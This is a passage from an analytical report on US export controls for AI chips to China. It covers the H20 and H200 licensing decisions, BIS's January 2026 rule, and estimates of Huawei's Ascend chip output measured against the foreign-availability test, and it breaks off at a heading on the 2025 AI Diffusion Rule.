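American toolmakers' main foreign rivals are in allied countries, whose governments can restrict the same exports. But the main foreign rival of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, is the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei makes Ascend chips for training and running AI systems, and no agreement with allies can stop it from selling them in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China. White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, but BIS made no finding of foreign availability. The Chinese government then held back large-scale imports of the chip.

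### How the limits led to the H20

The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length, so 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half the speed. If the formats give different results, the highest is used. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high that depend on skipping zeros in the data, but these don't count toward TPP.

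TPP leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China that had slower links but the same processing speed. A year later BIS dropped the condition on links, so slower links no longer exempted a chip, and added a limit based on TPP per square millimetre of chip.

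Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions started for a chip of its size. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, its leading chip elsewhere at the time. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, so the H20 was much better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP.

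The table uses the makers' published specifications. The MI325X comes from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation that includes the H20 and H200.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
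| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### From the H20 ban to the H200 announcement

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not weaken Hopper chips any further to comply, according to The Decoder.

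The administration changed course in July and began licensing H20 sales to approved buyers. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which told companies to stop buying H20s. The National (2025) cited reports that it was also investigating alleged "backdoor features" in the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Nvidia eventually sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licences.

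On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some White House officials saw the H20's failure as a win for Chinese chipmakers. These officials hoped China would accept a stronger chip, which would help keep technical standards built around American products.

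### What Huang, Lutnick and Sacks argued

Huang has made all three of the arguments that exporters often conflate. On an earnings call in May 2025, he argued that controls create a foreign supplier, saying that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he also argued that sales would make Chinese buyers dependent on American technology.

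In 2026 Huang added the claim that substitutes were already available. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* quotes him as saying that this was why China did not need Nvidia's chips. Yet according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*, he told CNBC that Chinese demand was "quite large" and that Nvidia had largely conceded the market to Huawei.

The two statements are consistent if Huang meant that China had enough chips for its military but not for its companies. He did tell Fox Business that China had "more than ample" technology for national security purposes, which would be relevant under Part 768 because it measures sufficient quantity by military need. But Huang is not a reliable source on that need. According to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026),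 he told congressional investigators on December 1, 2026, that he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them.

When the administration reversed the H20 decision in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. He stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Such dependence is plausible because many developers write programs with Nvidia's CUDA software and would have to adapt them for Huawei's chips. Lutnick did not show that this dependence would stop a government determined to make them switch.

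David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in December 2025 that by selling older chips to China "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. If export controls help Huawei become a supplier by removing Nvidia, its best competitor, then letting Nvidia back in should hurt Huawei. This would work only if Chinese companies bought H200s instead of Huawei's Ascend chips. If they are short of computing power and buy both, Huawei loses little and China gains computing power.

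### The reported assessment of Huawei

Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person familiar with the White House discussions, who said Trump allowed the sales after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. No official made this claim publicly.

Moolenaar, the House China committee chairman, quoted more of Bloomberg's account in a December 12 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips. They reportedly found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also reportedly expected Huawei's production capacity for its Ascend 910C chip to rise to "a few million" in 2026.

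Even if both findings were right, they would not amount to foreign availability under Part 768. The second is a forecast, but the legal test concerns present supply. The first compares whole systems, and Huawei's needs more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's. Three million Ascend chips would fill about 7,800 CloudMatrix systems. If each system equalled an NVL72, they would match about 560,000 Blackwell chips. That could be a great deal of computing power for an army, but far less than the figure of a few million suggests.

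The reported finding also undercuts the administration's decision to keep the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, since that ban would be pointless too if Huawei could match Blackwell systems in sufficient quantity. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument, because Chinese companies would have less reason to buy an older Nvidia chip if Huawei already matched the newer ones. They might still prefer H200s because they would need fewer chips for the same work and could use CUDA, but then Huawei's product would not be fully comparable in the ways that matter to buyers.

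Moolenaar objected that the comparison ignored aggregate compute, the total computing power available to a country, and he doubted that China could make the 910C at scale. Feith (2026) later told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence and analysis behind the decision. BIS's new export rule took effect that day and did not include any such analysis.

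### What the January 2026 rule requires

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for export to China or Macau only if it falls below the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second and has already been on sale in the United States. Both limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names alongside the H200. BIS therefore appears to have fitted the limits to existing American chips rather than to anything Huawei sold, much as the Clinton administration fitted its 1999 computer limits to Intel's next Pentium.

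The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- **Supply:** exports must not delay any order from an American customer or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume:** exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of US shipments.
- **Users:** the chips may not go to military or weapons users, even through remote access. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places.
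- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

BIS measures the volume cap in number of chips in its introduction to the rule, but in combined TPP in the legal text. For a single model the result is the same, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count starts at the chip's launch, so American purchases from 2024 still raise the limit on exports in 2026.

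The cap partly addresses criticism of the December announcement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire warned that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power that China could add in 2026. Before selling China that many under the cap, Nvidia would have to sell six million in the United States. But because the cap depends on American purchases, it doesn't help officials judge foreign availability, which requires knowing how many comparable chips China could get without Nvidia.

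The laboratory tests do not help with that question either. The laboratory, which must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, confirms that the exported chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated. Much of the evidence behind earlier computer and encryption decisions lacked that safeguard. BIS required independent proof of specifications that Nvidia had already published, but it did not require anyone to test a Huawei chip, even though the comparison with Huawei had reportedly persuaded the White House. Testing a CloudMatrix would be harder, but US agencies have investigated foreign products before. The National Security Agency bought foreign encryption products to examine in the 1990s, and BIS staff later visited a Chinese factory that was using a Chinese etching tool.

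Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where they are tested and incur a 25% tariff, before sending them to China. The tariff gives the government the share that Trump announced.

### The reasons BIS published

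BIS said the rule was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It intended the conditions to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American supplies. BIS did not mention Huawei, find that comparable chips were available from a foreign source, or explain how H200 sales fit the administration's AI Action Plan. The day before the rule took effect, the economist Oren Cass read a House committee the plan's statement that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security.

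BIS did not need a finding of foreign availability, because the H200 still requires a licence and officials can refuse any application. The 2018 export control act also let BIS skip the usual public comment period. When SEMI claimed that Chinese etching tools were available, the public had at least fifteen days to respond. Before the H200 policy changed, BIS had published nothing on the reported comparison with Huawei, and anyone who doubted the comparison had no formal chance to challenge it.

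### How China limited its purchases

Even before BIS issued the rule, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." He was citing a news report, and the Chinese government had not announced a decision. But in its next quarterly forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from selling AI computing products to Chinese data centres.

H200 sales began slowly, with shipments to customers based in China making up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter ending July 26, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge over the half-year.

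In the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about half of what it had earned there from the much weaker H20 in early 2025, before the licence requirement. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At roughly $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales or the reported 600,000 was too high.

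On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company after Huang resigned, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Chinese restrictions, politics in Washington, or both may explain it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chair as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The halt is therefore weaker evidence that China was rejecting Nvidia's chips than the earlier import limits were.

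### Can sales create dependence if China refuses them?

China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if China cannot easily do without them. The Chinese government stopped most purchases of the H20 and then rationed the H200, even though Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power. It was willing to accept a shortage to avoid depending on Nvidia. Individual companies may still depend on CUDA, but that gives the United States little power over a government that is already restricting their purchases.

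China's import limits are also evidence against the claim that Huawei's products are an adequate substitute. If Ascend chips were as good and as plentiful as the H200, the Chinese government would have less need to stop companies from buying American chips. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of those companies might have chosen Nvidia out of habit or for its software.

Sacks said China was rejecting the chips to "prop up and subsidize Huawei", and that its government had worked out that American sales were meant to take Huawei's customers. He still defended the offer, because the H200 was no longer state of the art. His explanation supports the claim that H200 sales would hurt Huawei, since China would have little reason to block chips that didn't threaten the company. But it also means the policy works only if the Chinese government cooperates, and Sacks did not explain why it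 would. In the same month, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry, even though the United States had just agreed to sell it the H200.

Huang's supporters could reply that American controls had taught China to distrust American suppliers. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, argues that the United States pushed China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them. China had set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, so the controls did not start that drive, but they probably strengthened it. Liu, however, uses her argument to criticize the H200 decision. In her view, China buys foreign technology to learn from it and intends to replace it later. If she is right, selling the chips again will not undo the effect of the earlier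 controls.

Huang renewed his case on December 1, 2026, after returning as chief executive. In prepared remarks to two House committees, he argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States was best served when the world's AI infrastructure was "built on American technology". He accepted that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The Senate statement contains no evidence about Huawei's products or output.

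The 5G comparison supports only part of his argument. Huawei did use a large home market to become a leading supplier abroad, and it could try to do the same with AI chips. But American export controls did not give it that lead, because the United States had no large maker of complete 5G networks whose sales they could restrict. By late 2026 the Chinese government was protecting Huawei's home market for AI chips by limiting imports that the United States had approved. Looser American rules would open that market only if China also lifted its own limits.

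## What Huawei can supply: the claim measured against the legal test

Huawei sells many AI chips in China, but foreign availability under Part 768 also depends on the chips' quality, source and quantity. As of late 2026, Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's H20, but they are a poor substitute for the H200 in training AI models. Some of them depend on foreign parts that US controls are meant to keep from Huawei. The company also can't meet demand in China, though it could probably meet the Chinese military's needs if officials defined those needs narrowly.

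### Availability in fact

Huawei easily passes this part of the test. By September 2026 it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

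Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei would have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia 8%. These shares do not show that supply is sufficient, because a company can lead a market that is short of chips. In an October interview published by 界面新闻 (Jiemian News, 2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Huawei had probably overtaken Nvidia in China but that its supply still fell far short of domestic demand.

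### Chip against chip

The table uses published specifications, most of them collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
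| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

Exporters who said that China could replace the H20 had a good case on quality. The 910C had five times the H20's TPP and four-fifths of its memory bandwidth, and the 950DT now matches the H20's bandwidth as well. The H200 is harder to replace because the 950DT has half the H200's TPP, which matters most in training, and 83% of its bandwidth, which matters most when a trained model generates text.

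Huawei's 2026 chips, the 950 series, have less processing power than the 910C because they contain less silicon. The 910C has two dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 665 square millimetres each, while the dies in the 950 series are about 400 square millimetres. Smaller dies are less likely to contain defects, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose them because it now relies more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

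Huawei's next generation of chips may come close to the H200. The company has announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips that performs up to 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to 财经网 (Caijing, 2026). That is about 1,950 trillion per chip, almost the same as the H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the first 960 model forward to the first quarter of 2027, but a claim filed today could not rely on that chip.

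### Server against server

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 on paper because it has many more chips. Each of its 910C chips performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while each Blackwell chip in an NVL72 performs about 2,500 trillion.

- **CloudMatrix:** 384 × 780 trillion = about 300,000 trillion operations per second
- **NVL72:** 72 × 2,500 trillion = 180,000 trillion operations per second

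Huawei's system is therefore about 1.7 times as fast, with 5.3 times as many chips. Adding chips to a system only helps if they can exchange data quickly, and Huawei has done this well. Optical cables let all 384 chips, spread over 16 cabinets, send data at full speed at the same time. Each chip sends 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in an NVL72.

This will be harder to sustain in larger systems. The Atlas 950 is supposed to link 8,192 chips, but the machine Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, Dong Jing (董静) reported. At full size, distant chips have to share parts of the network, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the network measurements an outsider would need to judge this.

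The extra chips also use more power. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts and an NVL72 about 145. For the same amount of computing, Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity. But electricity is a small part of the cost. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix uses about $290,000 of electricity a year, while its 384 chips would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate this inefficiency more easily than a shortage of chips.

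### Aggregate compute

Comparing single systems doesn't show that shortage. If each of the 1,000 supernodes Huawei has shipped contains 384 chips, together they match about 1,700 NVL72s. McGuire estimated that Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems by 2027. McGuire, who had worked on chip controls in the US government, told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that officials there had always assumed China could link its chips without losing performance. CloudMatrix therefore gave them no reason to change their view of China's total computing power, which depends on how many such systems Huawei can build.

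Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Software and reliability

These figures are peak speeds, and Huawei's customers probably get a smaller share of that speed in practice than Nvidia's customers do. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, that the 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, even though it has about 80% of the TPP. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia when Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish.

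Huawei's software, CANN, has improved since then. Customers preferred the 950PR to earlier chips partly because it works better with programs written for Nvidia's CUDA, Reuters (2026) reported. Xu said the 950DT had done well in training tests and that companies would train many models on it from 2027. So far, companies mostly use Huawei's chips to run finished models. In September 2026, DeepSeek and its leading Chinese rivals still did most of their training on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

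There is little evidence on reliability. McGuire says Ascend chips are substantially less reliable than Nvidia's but gives no failure rates. Huawei promises that its 960 system will be available 99.8% of the time, which would mean about 18 hours of downtime a year, but nobody can test that until it goes on sale. Part 768 counts maintainability and service life as part of quality, so BIS would need operating records from Chinese data centres, or a system of its own to test.

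### Whose parts are inside

A chip sold under a Chinese brand can still fail the requirement for a non-US source. In 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that Huawei's 910C contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and AI chips need it to read data fast enough.

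*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls on HBM and their enforcement.

Continuing supply would make a control ineffective, and the finished chips already in China are weak evidence of it. Exporters can argue that the origin of the parts in those chips no longer matters, because the United States cannot take the chips back. That is true, and BIS should count them when it estimates what the Chinese military already has. But if Huawei needs TSMC dies or Korean memory for next year's chips, the US government can still restrict that supply by enforcing its rules. BIS considers components under Part 768 for the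 same reason.

Counting chips made from illegally obtained parts would also have the odd result that the more Huawei evaded one control, the stronger the case would become for lifting another. Widespread evasion may show that a control on dies or memory is failing, but the remedy could just as well be better enforcement.

Applied strictly, this reasoning might rule out every advanced chip in the world, since even SMIC makes its chips with American, Dutch and Japanese tools. A sensible limit would be to disqualify a chip only if it depends on parts that Huawei must keep buying and that the United States or its allies can still withhold. Tools already installed at SMIC would not disqualify a chip, even though they need foreign spare parts and service.

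On that reading, the case for the 950 series is stronger than the case for the 910C. SMIC is expected to make most of the 950's dies, and Huawei designed the memory itself but has disclosed little about who manufactures it.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. A dash means that the source gave no comparable figure.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
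|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | 600,000 of the 910C; later, 1.5 million of all types | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

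Estimates of Huawei's output sometimes count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so that is enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. The Commerce Department did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether its figure of 200,000 chips excludes those with TSMC dies. McGuire's high case deliberately exaggerates Huawei's output to show that the company would trail Nvidia even then.

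Patel and colleagues estimated Huawei's output from the supply of parts. They found that SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei could use and that the limit was HBM. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910C chips. They calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

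Epoch AI's much higher figure for 2026 is consistent with this. It estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only 240,000 chips. The rest of its figure consists of 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory of the kind found in phones. However, Epoch's estimate does not independently confirm Patel and colleagues' analysis, because Epoch took its data on China's memory production and stockpile largely from SemiAnalysis, where they work. None of these researchers had access to Huawei's factory records.

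Even so, the estimates are all below the "few million" 910Cs that White House officials had reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make in 2026, and that gap matters for the H200 decision. McGuire's high case was only 1 million, and Epoch AI now puts the number at 430,000.

### Huawei's output in H200s

A 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with the H200's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H200. The 910C counts as 0.79, a ratio based on 16-bit speeds because the chip cannot process the newer 8-bit format directly. The table applies these ratios to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

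| Chip | Memory | Number | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of processing speed, Huawei's output comes to about 800,000 H200 equivalents. On either measure, much of the total depends on foreign memory. Without it, output falls to about 500,000, and most of that comes from the 950PR, which has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth.

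Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, hoped to sell 300,000 chips a year. McGuire estimates that its best model has 80% of the power of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, which would make 300,000 of them equal to about 75,000 H200s. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. These companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese HBM, so their output can't simply be added to Huawei's.

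Nobody has published a reliable figure for total Chinese demand, but Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, gave a partial one in the October interview. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train frontier models within two years, on clusters of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 chips each. Built with 950DTs, those clusters would together equal about 600,000 to 900,000 H200s. They would take four to six times the estimated 2026 output of the 950DT, before counting the chips needed to run the models for users. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of that year's estimated output. Liao works for the seller and may overstate demand, but Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, which is consistent with a shortage.

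American chip sales to China could easily exceed Huawei's output. The January 2026 volume cap would let Nvidia sell China the equivalent of Huawei's entire 2026 output if American customers had bought about 1.8 million H200s. The three million H200s that McGuire warned about would be 3.4 times that output. A control that blocks that many chips restricts China's supply.

Under Part 768, however, the relevant demand is what China's military needs. Suppose BIS put that at 100,000 H200 equivalents. The Chinese government could order Huawei to serve the military first, and the chips made with Chinese HBM alone would be enough. Huang's claim that China already has enough for its military is plausible on that basis. If BIS kept to its 2023 view that military and commercial programmes in China are hard to separate, and so counted commercial demand too, Huawei's supply would fall far short. For the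 H200, the quantity test therefore depends more on which demand BIS counts than on the disputed figures for Huawei's output.

### The case that the gap is closing

Expanding memory production is the main reason to expect Huawei's output to grow. CXMT processed about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's supply of usable HBM falls from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. SMIC is also expanding, and Huawei is building its own factories.

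CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. These companies can count on customers because the Chinese government limits imports. As Chinese laboratories move their work to Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia's software improved.

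Epoch AI still expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Nvidia's chips are improving too. Huawei may also have a difficult 2027, because its stockpile of foreign HBM is running out. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. (By processing speed, an H100 equals an H200.)

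Huawei could meet the legal test while still far behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but at least four times the three million H200s in McGuire's warning. China could then have enough chips to make a control on the H200 ineffective.

### Did the controls speed this up?

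Critics of the controls believe that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes the Chinese response as a "whole-of-nation effort". Xu gave a similar reason in October, saying that China could not rely on a supplier that agreed to sell it a chip one day and refused the next.

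The best evidence for this view is Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment, which, according to Patel and colleagues, rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. Oppo and Xiaomi still have their phone processors made by TSMC, which is free to supply them, while Huawei turned to SMIC after losing access to TSMC in 2020. This suggests that Chinese companies switch to domestic factories when they have to, though Huawei also receives unusual support from its government.

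Other evidence suggests that the controls held Huawei back. In 2019 Huawei had a competitive AI chip, made by TSMC, that McGuire considers the most powerful in the world on paper at the time. He says that after losing TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and that the next one compared less well with its rivals than the 2019 chip had. Patel and colleagues blame the HBM controls for keeping Huawei's output far below what its supply of dies would allow.

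Both sides can be right because they describe different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, while restrictions on tools, memory and TSMC's services limited what it could make for them. The technology policy institute ITIF accordingly opposes sweeping bans on chips but supports controls on the most advanced tools (ITIF, 2025). As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, exports of Nvidia's H200 would barely reduce its current sales, though they could still make it less willing to invest.

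It is hard to say what would have happened without the controls, because worldwide demand for AI chips soared soon after the October 2022 rules, while China increased its subsidies and later restricted American chips itself. Huawei's growth from 507,000 chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025 is a poor guide to Chinese manufacturing, because many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

Investment plans approved before each new control would show what Huawei, SMIC and CXMT already intended to build. The order records of Chinese cloud companies from April to July 2025, when the United States stopped H20 sales, would help show whether the ban gave Huawei business it would not otherwise have had. It did if those companies bought more Ascend chips than they had planned and returned to Nvidia when sales resumed. Regular teardowns of new Ascend chips would show how much of Huawei's growth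 came from Chinese factories. Nvidia probably knows which H20 orders it lost. The Chinese companies know what they bought instead, but have little reason to tell BIS.

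## Third countries: the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the 2026 remote access rule

Huawei cannot meet demand in China, but American companies have also warned that if they cannot sell freely in the Gulf, South-East Asia or Brazil, Huawei will take their customers there. They made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped AI chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned that rule before companies had to comply. In November 2026 it imposed narrower controls on third countries, because Chinese companies were getting American computing power through those countries.

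### When the buyer is not the adversary

Controls on chip sales to China are meant to limit China's computing power, so every Huawei chip that a Chinese company installs makes them less effective. Controls on sales to Malaysia are meant to stop anyone there from shipping chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies. The US government does not object to Malaysia itself having computing power, so a Huawei chip in a Malaysian data centre does not defeat the controls' purpose. While Huawei's output is limited, each chip it exports also leaves one fewer for buyers in China.

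The United States stands to lose customers and influence in third countries. The argument that exports keep buyers dependent on American technology is stronger there than in China, because Gulf governments do not block imports of Nvidia's chips, and a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's software has a reason to keep buying American hardware. Exporters still have to show that Huawei could supply these buyers if American companies did not.

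### The tiers and caps of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some buyers. Companies based in 18 allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Licence applications for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland, India, Israel and the Gulf states, had a cap on how many of these chips it could import.

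The table converts the main limits for this middle group into Nvidia H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Limit (TPP) | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved data centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved data centre company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

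A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its country's cap doubled. Large American cloud companies could apply for a separate approval to build around the world, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. BIS set the limits for approved companies about a year behind the cluster sizes it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

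The rule also controlled the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and BIS applied its own foreign availability test to them. It exempted models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations because similar ones were already available from foreign sources, which would make a control ineffective. It also exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best model whose weights anyone could download. As published models improved, the control would have loosened automatically. The chip caps had no such mechanism. Officials would review the caps each year, but the rule did not tie them to what Huawei could supply.

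### What the companies said

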